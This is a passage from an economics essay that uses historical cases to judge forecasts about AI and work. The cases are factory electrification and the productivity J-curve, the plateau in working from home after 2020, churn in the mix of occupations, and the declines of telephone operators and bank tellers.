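To use a technology like electric power, companies need more than new buildings and motors. They also have to redraw the floor plan, work out the new order of tasks and train people, and their accounts rarely record the result as an asset. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) described how this distorts productivity statistics, an effect they called the productivity J-curve. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) cite this effect as one reason the gains from a general-purpose technology can show up late.

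Productivity is output divided by inputs. When a factory reorganises, statisticians count the hours spent reorganising as an input but don't count the better-organised factory as an output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level. Later, the new organisation helps the factory make more goods. Statisticians count the goods but don't count the organisation as an input, so measured productivity rises above its true level.

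Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. Ten of them spend two years redesigning the factory. They then go back to making goods, and the 100 workers together produce 115 units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Units made | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
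| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.13 |

The last column counts the redesign as ten units of output in each of the two years. From year 3, it subtracts two units a year for use of the new design, which is 10% of the 20 units it took to create. Measured productivity drops by 10% and then jumps by 28% in a single year, while corrected productivity rises by 13% without ever dropping.

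A forecaster who saw only the measured figures for years 1 and 2 could easily conclude that the technology had failed. The slowdown in American manufacturing before 1919 fits this account, but it is weak evidence because it was small and the First World War disrupted industry in the same decade. Studies of individual factories and counties have found gains soon after electrification, so any dip there was probably short.

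### What happened to workers

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926, including 714 cotton mills. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Better-managed mills may have electrified first, so Damron compared how each mill changed after electrifying with how mills that hadn't electrified changed over the same period. Output per worker rose by about 10%. The number of workers didn't change significantly, but each worker tended more spindles.

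The best-paid workers gained most. The highest wage in a mill rose by about 4.5% for men and 3.5% for women, while the lowest wages didn't move. Damron attributes this to the new layouts needing less unskilled labour, especially for moving materials, which took over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill according to a 1934 estimate. Textile workers in the 1920s complained that mills were pushing them to run more machines each.

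In other North Carolina industries, electrified factories paid 16% more on average than those without electricity and produced over 30% more per worker, so a smaller share of the value of their output went to wages. These gaps partly reflect which factories chose to electrify. When Damron followed 1,140 factories from 1915 to 1920, the gains were smaller, and the fall in the share going to wages was no longer statistically significant.

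Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, studied industries in large urban US counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry cheap electricity far, so they compared counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant with counties further away. Within each county, they compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with those that had used little. If electricity raised productivity, the heavy power users should have gained more relative to the light users in counties near a plant.

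Electricity raised productivity quickly near power plants. By 1900, an industry there at the 75th percentile of power use had gained 4% in output per worker relative to one at the 25th percentile. By 1920 the gain was 11%. Employment also grew on average, though less reliably than output. Electricity brought more jobs where firms had been small to begin with, but where firms had been large, productivity rose without employment growth, perhaps because large firms with few competitors took the savings as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more.

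The two studies have different findings on skill. Fiszbein and colleagues found that the share of craftsmen fell and the share of low-skilled production workers rose, whereas in the mills Damron studied, the pay gap between the best and worst paid widened. Both findings could be true, since one study counts occupations and the other compares the top and bottom wages within a mill. Neither is evidence that factory work returned to its old form once the machinery was established.

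### Forecasting factory work in 1900, 1910 and 1920

To see how well a status quo prior would have done, suppose a forecaster assumed that each decade would repeat the one before. Output per hour and total hours would grow by the same percentage again, and the electric share would gain the same number of points. Nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time, because the economist John Kendrick did not publish the productivity figures until 1961. The table uses the nearest census years and the same units as before.

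| Forecast | Electric share: forecast, actual | Output per hour: forecast, actual | Total hours: forecast, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1899 to 1909 | 9.4, **24.7** | 168.6, **166.5** | 240.3, **255.5** |
| From 1909 to 1919 | 44.5, **53.1** | 189.6, **186.6** | 354.0, **320.4** |
| From 1919 to 1929 | 81.5, **78.4** | 209.1, **321.5** | 401.8, **304.9** |

The first two forecasts of output per hour were less than 2% too high, but the third was 35% too low. A forecaster could have made accurate forecasts with the rule for twenty years and then missed the largest change in the series.

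Forecasting how widely a technology will spread is a separate problem from forecasting its effects. The forecasts of electricity's spread were far too low in 1899 and almost exactly right in 1919. Someone in 1919 could therefore have predicted the spread of electric power to within about three percentage points and still had no idea how it was about to change factory work.

The 1919 forecast of total hours was 32% too high. Factories made 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work. A simpler version of the status quo prior, which assumes no change, would have been off by only 5%. But its forecasts of total hours would have been 28% too low in 1899 and 20% too low in 1909, when factory work was still expanding fast. Its forecasts of output per hour would have been off by 12% in 1899, 11% in 1909 and 42% in 1919.

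An enthusiast's forecast would have been less accurate than the continuity forecast for most of this period. Suppose someone believed the reports that Crocker collected and expected every factory to gain 30% on top of normal growth within ten years. That forecast would have been 32% too high in both 1909 and 1919. It would have been 15% too low for 1929, because the surge, when it came, was larger than the enthusiast expected. Averaged over the three decades, the continuity forecast missed by about 13% and the enthusiast's by about 26%.

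A forecast in 1929 that output per hour would keep growing at its 1920s rate would also have been wrong, overestimating the 1937 level by 32%. Growth had largely returned to its earlier rate, about 2% a year, partly because of the Depression. The level of productivity, however, stayed far above its earlier trend.

### Was it really electricity?

The most serious doubt about this history is that something other than electric power may have driven the surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. In the same years, Ford's moving assembly line was spreading and large firms with professional managers were taking over much of industry.

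David and Wright accept much of this. They see the surge as the result of two mostly separate developments coming together, electrification and a new labour market with high wages and lower turnover. Their case for electricity rests partly on the breadth of the surge, since productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Output per unit of capital also improved more in industries that had electrified further.

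In Britain, labour costs rose about as fast as in the United States between 1913 and 1924, but the later rise in productivity growth was much smaller, so higher wages can't have been enough by themselves. The comparison is rough, because Britain also had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets. In Japan, one set of estimates shows manufacturing productivity growth doubling in the 1920s as factories electrified, without any American-style change in immigration, but an older set shows slow growth in that decade.

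Growth accounting divides growth among its sources. Using this method, David in 1990 and later Bakker and colleagues credited electricity with between a quarter and a half of the 1920s growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined), according to Damron. David and Wright put that growth at 5.3% a year, up from 0.2% in the previous decade. Even if electricity accounted for half of it, the other half would still have been a sharp increase over the previous decade.

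The factory-level gains are also too small to explain the surge on their own. If electrified factories produced 10% to 30% more per worker, raising the electric share from 53% to 78% would have increased average output per worker by only 2% to 7%, but the actual rise was 72%. This calculation leaves out improvements that spread to every firm. It also leaves out factories that already had motors and switched from group to unit drive in the 1920s, where David and Wright would expect large gains. Still, anyone who uses electrification as a precedent should be careful about crediting one technology with all of the decade's productivity growth.

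A second objection is that the delay was specific to factories, because factory buildings are expensive and last a long time. This is partly right. In Damron's data, mills run entirely on electricity were much more productive than mills that had added it to steam or water power, which suggests that the old equipment got in the way, though the mills may have differed in other ways. But buildings can't have been the only obstacle, because the Government Printing Office fitted its extra presses into an existing building, and machine makers and utilities took decades to catch up everywhere.

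Fiszbein and colleagues think earlier research overstated how much the cost of reorganising factories delayed the gains from electric power. They found gains by 1900 near hydroelectric plants, but only in 1930 when they compared industries across the whole country, as earlier researchers had. They think the main barrier was the lack of cheap power in most places. Damron's results partly support this view, since factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify.

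Lack of power probably explains much of the delay before the First World War, but it is a less convincing explanation for when productivity surged. The advantage that Fiszbein and colleagues measured had stopped growing by 1920, just as national productivity began to rise rapidly, and by then more than half of factory power was already electric. The evidence fits a mixed explanation, in which the availability of cheap power determined the pace of change at first and the rebuilding of factories mattered more later.

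The length of the delay also depended on a country's starting conditions. Britain did not create the board that built its national grid until 1926, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japanese factories were more completely electrified than American ones by 1930. Japanese firms could adopt a technology that others had spent decades improving, and many small workshops went straight from hand tools to electric motors, so they had no steam engines to replace.

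## Why did working from home settle at about a quarter of workdays?

Before 2020, working from home spread even more slowly than electric motors had in factories. Then it jumped within weeks, and about a third of the jump has lasted. The table gives the share of full paid workdays that Americans aged 20 to 64 spent at home. The figures up to June 2023 come from *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023), and the last one comes from *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

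| Date | Full paid days at home (%) |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.6 |
| 1995 | 2.2 |
| 2005 | 3.4 |
| 2019 | 7.2 |
| May 2020 | 61.5 |
| June 2023 | 28.1 |
| July 2026 | about 26 |

The share of workdays worked from home rose by 54 percentage points between 2019 and May 2020, and 19 of those points remained in July 2026. At most an eighth of the jump in online shopping lasted.

The 61.5% peak makes the later fall in working from home look bigger than it was. In May 2020, 40% of the people surveyed were working from home, 26% were working at their usual workplace and 34% weren't working at all. The 61.5% leaves out the people who weren't working, many of whom had jobs that can't be done from home. When restaurants and shops reopened and their staff went back, the home share would have fallen even if no home worker had returned to an office. If everyone who wasn't working had been at a workplace instead,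 the peak would have been about 40%.

Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting rise in working from home with almost 40 years of growth at the old pace. That figure depends heavily on how the old pace is calculated. From 1975 to 2019, the share of workdays worked from home rose by an average of 0.15 percentage points a year, and at that rate going from 7.2% to 26% would have taken another 125 years. If the share had instead kept growing by the same percentage each year (about 5.8%), it would have taken 23 years.

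Working from home has not returned to its old level, trend or growth rate. The share of workdays worked from home is more than three times what it was in 2019, and the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have taken it to only about 9% by 2026. The share used to rise slowly, but it has fallen slightly since 2023.

### How researchers count a day at home

Most of the figures since 2020 come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), which Barrero, Bloom and Davis have run online every month since May 2020. Up to 10,000 US residents report whether they worked a full day (six hours or more) on each day of the previous week and, if so, where.

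For the survey described in *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025), market research firms invite people from their existing panels without telling them the topic. The researchers drop the fastest 15% or so of respondents, then another 12% who fail attention checks, one of which asks the colour of grass but tells people to pick purple. They leave out anyone who earned less than $10,000 in the previous year and weight the rest to match the US workforce by age, sex, education and earnings.

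Interviewers for the government's American Time Use Survey phone people and go through everything they did over 24 hours, including where they did it. In 2023, 19.8% of full workdays in these time diaries were worked from home, compared with almost 29% in the SWAA. The diary sample leaves out the self-employed, and dropping them and contractors from the SWAA closes almost half the gap. The diary figure rises to 25% if any day with at least two hours of work counts as a workday.

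The government's main monthly jobs survey put the share of hours worked at home even lower, at 14.3%. Its question began by mentioning the pandemic, which may have led people to leave out home working unrelated to Covid. When Buckman and colleagues tried a reworded version on their own respondents, the share rose by 3 percentage points.

*How Many People Work From Home?* (Decker 2026) argues that the usual estimate of 27% is too high, though Decker ended up thinking that many more people work from home than he had assumed. The SWAA's designers accept that their respondents may be more comfortable online than the average worker. The comparison over time is also a problem, because the 7.2% for 2019 comes from the time diaries and the 26% for 2026 comes from the SWAA. The share rose a bit less than threefold in the diaries alone, from 7.2% in 2019 to 19.8% in 2023, compared with fourfold in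 the SWAA series.

The sources agree that working from home levelled off, but disagree about where. The number of people swiping into offices tracked by Kastle, a security company, settled in the second half of 2022 at around 50% of the number in early February 2020. Phone location data from another company, Placer.ai, showed that visits to office buildings had levelled off by the spring of 2023, and were 28% lower in October 2024 than in January 2020.

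A single month's SWAA figure means little, because the figure ranged from 24.5% to 27.3% between November 2025 and March 2026, according to FRED's *Work from Home Rate*.

### Scoring the forecasts

In 2020, business leaders disagreed about what would happen after the pandemic. Reed Hastings of Netflix said of working from home, "I don't see any positives." The head of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid thought the company had adapted "unbelievably well." Tim Cook of Apple expected something in between.

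*Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) forecast in April 2021 that 20% of full workdays would take place at home after the pandemic, down from about 45% at the time. The forecast was based on nine months of surveys, in which workers said their employers planned for them to work from home on an average of 21.3% of workdays in 2022 and later.

"Why Working from Home Will Stick" gave five reasons for expecting the change to last. Working from home had gone better than people expected, with nearly six in ten home workers saying they were more productive than they had expected and only 14% saying they were less productive. People had already spent an average of 15 hours and $561 setting themselves up to work from home. The stigma had faded, and two thirds of respondents said that people they knew now had a better opinion of working from home. Many expected to stay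 wary of crowds, and only 28% planned to return fully to their old activities once vaccines were widely available. Finally, inventors had turned to remote-work technology, whose share of new US patent applications more than doubled between January and September 2020.

Some of these reasons should have weakened by now. Laptops bought in 2020 are near the end of their useful lives, and most people no longer plan their week around the risk of infection. The share of workdays done at home has slipped only a little since 2023, which suggests that equipment and fear of infection mattered less than what people had learned about working from home.

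The next table compares the forecasts with the 26% of July 2026.

| Forecast | Share of days at home (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the 2019 level | 7 | 19 too low |
| Return to the 2005–19 trend | 9 | 17 too low |
| Executives, February 2021 | 15 | 11 too low |
| Barrero and colleagues, April 2021 | 20 | 6 too low |
| Stays at the average for May 2020 to March 2021 | 49 | 23 too high |
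| Stays at the May 2020 peak | 61 | 35 too high |

In early 2021, a forecaster could have taken the status quo to be either the pre-pandemic 7% of workdays worked from home or the level at the time, about 45%. Neither was close to where working from home settled. Forecasts that offices would refill were wrong by 17 to 19 percentage points, and forecasts that most work would stay remote were wrong by more.

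The executives' forecast was more accurate than the table suggests. It came from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and when the same survey asked about actual working arrangements in November 2024, the answer was 20%, 5 points above the forecast. Barrero and colleagues' forecast should be compared with the SWAA, which it was based on, rather than with the time diaries, whose 19.8% it almost matches.

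Both surveys were too low by a similar amount, but far closer than the simple forecasts. They asked about the plans of the people who would make the decision, information that the 2019 level and the 2020 peak didn't contain. One likely cause of the SWAA's shortfall is that the researchers counted workers as never working from home if their employers hadn't yet discussed it. Some of those workers probably got days at home later. An earlier version of Barrero and colleagues' paper put the figure at 22%, and July 2021 slides by Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021) gave a range of 20 to 25%.

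Their next forecast has done worse so far. In July 2023, Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023) predicted that working from home would keep growing. They thought the pandemic had caused a one-off jump and also sped up later growth, because companies were putting more research into the tools for remote work. *Work from home, AI, and the labor market* (Davis, 2024) forecast a modest rise over the next five years, and about 500 executives surveyed in July 2023 also expected a modest rise by 2028. The share of workdays at home in the SWAA has instead fallen from 28% to about 26%. These forecasts still have two or three years to run, but the researchers who correctly expected a lasting increase in working from home seem to have been wrong about its continued growth.

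### What people could do from home and what they did

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used data on the activities each occupation involves to estimate that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. Like an AI exposure score, this estimate measures what is possible, and the pandemic provides an unusually good test of it.

In 2019 only 7% of workdays were worked from home, at most a fifth of the potential that Dingel and Neiman estimated. In May 2020, when employers had little choice, 40% of all SWAA respondents, including those who weren't working, were working from home. That is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%, although the survey left out low earners, whose jobs are harder to do remotely. Their figure was therefore a good estimate of how far home working could go under pressure.

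Dingel and Neiman's estimate of the share of people who could work entirely from home was a poor guide to what people would do once they could choose. Barrero and colleagues found that in the year to August 2026, 12% of full-time employees worked entirely from home, about a third of that estimate. Another 26% split the week between home and the workplace, and 62% were on site every day.

That split explains why the total came to about a quarter. In 2021, Barrero and colleagues estimated that about half of employees could do at least some work from home, and that their employers typically planned on two days a week. Half of employees working two days out of five at home gives 20% of workdays. In today's mix, fully remote employees contribute 12 percentage points and hybrid employees contribute about 10 if they average two days at home, for a total of 22% of full-time employees' workdays. The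 SWAA found the same share in November 2024 among full-time employees of established firms. Self-employed people, who are about four times as likely as employees to be fully remote, push the national figure higher.

Two days a week at home seems to have roughly suited both managers and workers. Managers told the researchers they wanted people in the office at least three days a week for company culture, motivation and new ideas. Workers valued the option of working from home two or three days a week at about 7% of their pay.

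Employers in the same line of business made very different choices about remote work. *The Evolution of Work from Home*, by Barrero and colleagues, describes research on job adverts for engineers at four large carmakers in America. In 2019, almost none of the adverts allowed any remote work. By 2022, the share that did was still zero at Tesla, but 8% at Ford, 23% at General Motors and 45% at Honda. The engineers' tasks can't have differed that much between companies, so most of the spread must come from how managers chose to organise the work. An estimate based on which tasks can be done from home would have given roughly the same number for all four companies.

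### The slow slide since 2022

Employers have tried to bring people back, with some success. The journalist Emily Davis (2026), in *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026*, reported that US office visits rose 6% between January and June, although hybrid schedules still seemed likely to last in some markets.

Government surveys for 2025 show little change in working from home. In one, nearly 22% of workers had worked from home at least part of the time, one percentage point lower than in 2024 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Despite return-to-office-crackdowns, remote work is alive and well*, 2026). In another, based on time diaries, 34.9% of full-time workers did at least some work at home on an average day, up from 33.4% (Allwork.Space, *More Americans Worked From Home In 2025, Despite Return-To-Office Push*, 2026). The second figure includes people who only answered email for an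 hour in the evening, and the average time people spend working at home has fallen since 2021.

The share of full paid days worked at home has declined most clearly among graduates. The table gives this share by education, from the SWAA. The 2026 column covers only part of the year.

| Education | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
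| One to three years of college | 27.6 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 23.1 |
| Four-year degree | 37.2 | 34.8 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Graduate degree | 39.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 32.7 |

Barrero and colleagues describe these patterns as stabilising since about 2023. That fits people without any college education, but among people with a four-year degree, the share of workdays spent at home has fallen 4 points since 2023, with more than half of the drop in the latest year. This group works from home most, and its share is slowly moving back towards the old level. At the pace of the past four years, about 1.6 points a year, it would still take about 15 years to fall to 7%.

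Office mandates also change less than their announcements imply. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2025) report in *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View* that 70% of firms don't monitor whether employees meet their on-site requirements. Being in the office doesn't restore the old way of working either. In a survey of college-educated Americans, Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *Remote Work from the Office*, found that people spent about half of their office days entirely on video calls or working alone, mainly because their teammates were in other offices or at home. A forecaster who considered only whether people would return to the office would have missed this change.

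Employees still want more days at home than they get. Among people who have worked from home at some point since 2020, the gap has stayed at about half a day a week. Employers have kept planning for 1.3 to 1.5 days a week at home, close to what people do, so the survey shows no sign that they are about to end working from home.

### The same pattern in other countries

The plateau isn't peculiar to the United States. For *The Global Persistence of Work from Home*, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2025) surveyed 16,422 full-time workers with degrees in 40 countries between November 2024 and February 2025. In the 22 countries they had also surveyed in 2022 and 2023, the average number of days worked from home each week fell from 1.6 in 2022 to 1.33 in 2023, then only slightly, to 1.27, in the latest survey. The evidence for a plateau comes only from those 22 countries, because the data for the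 other 18 show only the current level.

Graduates in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia typically work 1.5 to 2 days a week at home, while those in several East Asian countries average well below one day. The countries' ranking hardly changed from one survey to the next. Larger homes and more jobs in finance and technology probably explain some of the American lead.

The length of the shock mattered too. Barrero and colleagues report that in early 2022, people worked from home more, and employers planned more home working, in countries and regions that had longer and stricter lockdowns. South Korea and Taiwan kept deaths low without long closures, so their firms had less practice at remote work and less reason to invest in it. Countries differ in many other ways, but this pattern fits the idea that people had to try remote work for a while before they would keep it.

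### Why it didn't happen sooner

The tools for working from home were ready before the pandemic. Zoom, Slack and Dropbox didn't exist in 2000, but by 2018 all three were available and more than 70% of American adults had broadband at home. Yet in 2019 only about one workday in 14 was worked from home.

Part of the explanation is that trying something new is difficult, and the pandemic forced people to do it, as the London strike did. The rest is coordination, as with video meetings. In Barrero and colleagues' 2021 model, remote work's advantage over the traditional way of working grows as more other firms adopt it.

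Suppose office work is worth 100 to a firm, and remote work is worth 90 plus half a point for every 1% of workdays that people elsewhere spend at home. In 2019, with 7% of days at home, remote work is worth 93.5, so the firm stays in the office. A lockdown then cuts the value of office work to 50. The firm goes remote, as does everyone else who can, and with 61% of days at home, remote work is worth about 120.

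When the lockdown ends, office work is worth 100 again. With 26% of days across the economy still worked from home, remote work is worth 103, so the firm keeps it, even though its business and software are the same as in 2019. At another firm, remote work starts at 80 instead of 90 and is now worth only 93, so that firm goes back to the office. Because firms differ in this way, the share of days worked from home settles between its old level and its peak. If that share fell below 20%, the first firm would go back to the office too.

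In a later version of their paper, Barrero and colleagues estimate that the experiments forced on people by the pandemic explain over 90% of the rise in home working since 2019. The estimate comes from a model fitted to their own surveys, so it depends on the model's assumptions. It also relies on productivity gains reported by people who mostly like working from home.

Steven Davis regards remote work as an exception to the usual slow spread of new technology, because the pandemic struck suddenly when everything people needed to work from home was already in place. He thinks the same change would otherwise have taken decades.

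No event like the pandemic has forced employers to adopt AI all at once, which is a reason to expect its use to spread more like home working did before 2020 than after. But the slow growth before 2020 didn't show how much work people could do from home once everyone did it together. If an AI tool's value depends on whether clients, suppliers and rivals use it too, a long period of slow adoption would be weak evidence that little will change.

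## How fast has technology changed the mix of jobs in the past?

The mix of occupations usually changes slowly, even when a powerful technology is driving it. In 1880, more than 40% of American workers were farmers or farm labourers. Machines replaced most of that labour, but farming's share of employment fell by only about 4 percentage points a decade, reaching 3% in 1970. Where people work can change much faster. In the spring of 2020, millions of Americans started working from home within weeks, but most of them kept the same occupation.

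### How to measure churn

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, used census records and later surveys to compare the pace of change since 1880. They sorted jobs into 20 broad groups and worked out each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade. Then they added up the changes, counting losses and gains alike as positive numbers. Here is the same calculation for an invented economy with three occupations:

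| Occupation | Share at start (%) | Share at end (%) | Size of change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Factory work | 35 | 36 | 1 |
| Office work | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 12 |

By their measure, churn in this economy is 12 percentage points, but only 6% of employment has moved. The measure counts every shift twice, because farming's 6-point loss appears again as the other two occupations' gains. Halving their figure gives occupational churn as a share of employment.

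Churn is also a net measure, so if a thousand clerks become nurses and a thousand nurses become clerks, the moves cancel out. It counts changes from every cause, including immigration and women's entry into paid work. It leaves out changes within each of the 20 groups, so it probably wouldn't count a telephone operator who became a typist.

### The busiest and quietest periods

The years from 1940 to 1970 were the most disruptive. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and the share in transport jobs fell from 15% to 8% as cars took over from railways. Together, these losses mean that at least 20% of employment moved between groups in thirty years, or about 7% a decade. The period from 1880 to 1900 was also more disruptive than any decade of the computer age, though the 1890 records are missing, so the figure covers twenty years instead of ten.

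Deming and colleagues found that the mix of jobs changed most slowly from 1990 to 2017, when computers and the internet spread through most offices. In *False Alarmism* (2017), ITIF, a think tank that favours faster technological change, also found that job churn was at a historic low, based on data going back to 1850, and urged people to stop worrying about it.

Between 2010 and 2019, churn in the mix of jobs was lower than in almost every decade since the 1880s. When Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s, so most of the change came within about three years. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, while STEM jobs grew from 6.5% in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. For decades, employment had grown in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations and shrunk in the middle, which economists call job polarisation.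 But from 2016 to 2022, low-paid and middle-paid jobs each lost about 2 percentage points of employment share, and high-paid jobs gained slightly more than 4.

Part of this acceleration comes from measuring a longer period. The new figures cover 12 years in one version and 14 in the other, while most of the earlier ones cover ten. At a steady pace, ten years of change would be 17% smaller than the first figure and 29% smaller than the second. Deming and colleagues couldn't tell whether the recent churn was a temporary response to the pandemic or an early effect of AI. They thought it was too soon for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to have had a visible effect.

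The base rate for change in the mix of jobs depends on how far back a forecaster looks. Someone in 2019 who used the previous thirty years would have expected very little change over the next few years, and would have been wrong. Using the record since 1880, they would have allowed for much more, but most of the upheaval in that record came from the decline of farming, which can't happen again.

### Telephone operators

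National churn figures don't show what happens to the people in a shrinking occupation. Early telephone calls went through an operator, usually a young woman, who connected the two lines by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed mechanical switches in more than half of it.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross studied how automating telephone operation affected young women's work. Cities automated at different times, which let the researchers compare cities that had automated with those that hadn't yet. They also used family-tree data to find the same women in later censuses.

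The machines eliminated most operator jobs, but young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have work as those before them. They became typists and secretaries, or took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. But ten years later, the women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in a lower-paying occupation or to have stopped working.

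A forecaster would have been right to predict that young women's employment would stay the same, but wrong to predict that operators would be fine. People forecasting AI's effects often confuse these two predictions, because the employment rate can stay stable while the people who held the old jobs suffer large losses.

According to *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the published version of the study, the switches did little for productivity and did not create the new jobs. The next generation of young women was fortunate that other employers wanted more typists just as AT&T wanted fewer operators. If a technology had automated both kinds of work at once, they would have had fewer jobs to turn to.

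The job of telephone operator also lasted long after the technology to replace it existed. In a separate study, Feigenbaum and Gross asked why AT&T took nearly a century to automate switching. Almost everything else the company did depended on the operators, so it had to adapt its organisation and the machines before the two could work together. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the equipment improved and those markets grew. Factory owners faced a similar problem when they replaced line shafts with electric motors.

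### Bank tellers

People who doubt that machines destroy jobs often cite bank tellers. American banks started installing cash machines in the 1970s and had about 400,000 of them by 2010, yet the number of tellers didn't fall until decades after the first machines arrived.

| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 500,000 | no figure |
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
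| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2015 | no figure | 264,000 |
| 2019 | no figure | 241,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

The full-time numbers come from FRED's *Employed full time*. The 1980 figure for all tellers is from *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* (Autor, 2015). The 2002, 2007 and 2011 figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the May 2007 and May 2011 editions of the same survey. CU Times (2024) reported the survey's 2023 figure. The 2010 and 2025 figures are from the Bureau's careers handbook, where the counting method may differ slightly.

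*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) explained why bank tellers had lasted so long. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks competing for customers then increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Together, these changes imply 18.6 urban tellers in 2004 for every 20 in 1988, so the new branches made up for most of the loss in cities. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

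Autor repeated the story the same year, but added that bank deregulation had also encouraged new branches and that tellers had become a smaller share of all workers. He warned readers not to treat the case as typical.

The story spread more widely than the warning. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) traces it from Bessen to other economists and bloggers, and then to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who cited it in 2017 as a reason not to fear job losses from technology. More recently, J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told an interviewer that there were more tellers than when the cash machine was created. In 2025, there were about a third fewer tellers than in 1980. Schickling (2026), chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, used the example in August 2026 to argue that predictions of disappearing jobs are too simple.

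The story about bank tellers covered thirty years, ending in 2010, just before the number of tellers fell sharply. When Bessen and Autor published their accounts in 2015, there were already a fifth fewer full-time tellers than in 2010. The story was persuasive because thirty years seems long enough to settle the question.

Government forecasters made a similar mistake. In 2012, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of bank tellers would rise by 1% between 2010 and 2020, to 567,300. It expected branch growth to slow and online banking to reduce demand for tellers, which were the main reasons for the coming fall, but it still forecast almost no change. By 2019, before the pandemic, the number of full-time tellers had dropped by 27%.

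Oks attributes the fall to banking by phone. The number of bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%, mostly in wealthier areas where people were quicker to bank online. This evidence is weaker than the city-by-city comparison for telephone operators, because other things also changed for banks after 2008. The explanation is still plausible, because a cash machine did part of a teller's work inside a branch, while a phone gave customers less reason to visit one. A forecaster who understood the cash machine perfectly could still have missed the fall, since it came from a different technology.

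The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that the number of bank tellers will fall 13%, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035. If the number kept shrinking at its average pace since 2010, about 3.3% a year, it would be about 243,000 in 2035. If it stayed where it has been since 2023, it would be about 339,000. Both are status quo forecasts, one assuming a constant rate of decline and the other a constant number of tellers, and they differ by nearly 100,000 jobs.

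### Why a break can look like a recession

The decline in tellers was not steady. Between 2007 and 2022, the number of full-time tellers fell by 178,000. Of those, 59,000 went between 2007 and 2011 and 77,000 between 2019 and 2022. About three quarters of the loss came in seven of the fifteen years, during and just after two recessions. (The yearly figures are noisy, so the exact size of each step is uncertain.)

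The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine jobs in the United States, which consist mostly of repetitive tasks that follow set procedures, such as processing payments or working on an assembly line. They found that since the 1980s, nearly all the decline in these jobs has happened in and around recessions, and the jobs did not return in the recoveries. This helps to explain why employment was slow to recover after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008–09.

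One likely reason is that reorganising costs less in a recession. When business is good, a firm that stops to change how it works loses sales, and it may need every worker it has. In a recession, it has fewer sales to lose and is probably cutting staff anyway. When orders return, it can use the software instead of rehiring.

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 jobs, and improving software makes 1,000 of them unnecessary each year. Firms keep everyone on for eight good years, so employment doesn't change. Then, in a recession, firms cut the 8,000 jobs they no longer need and another 4,000 because orders are down, which leaves 88,000. When orders recover, the 4,000 jobs return and employment settles at 92,000.

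During the eight good years, a forecaster looking at the employment figures would have concluded that the software had no effect. In the recession, all 12,000 job losses would have looked like part of an ordinary downturn, and a forecast that employment would return to its old level would have been 8,000 too high. Only the incomplete recovery showed that some of the losses were lasting.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and treat a temporary fall in hiring as permanent. If hiring falls in an occupation with high AI exposure while the economy is weak, the cause may be an ordinary recession, and some or all of the jobs may come back. The first few quarters of data are unlikely to show whether AI or a recession is the cause.

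### New firms and new job titles

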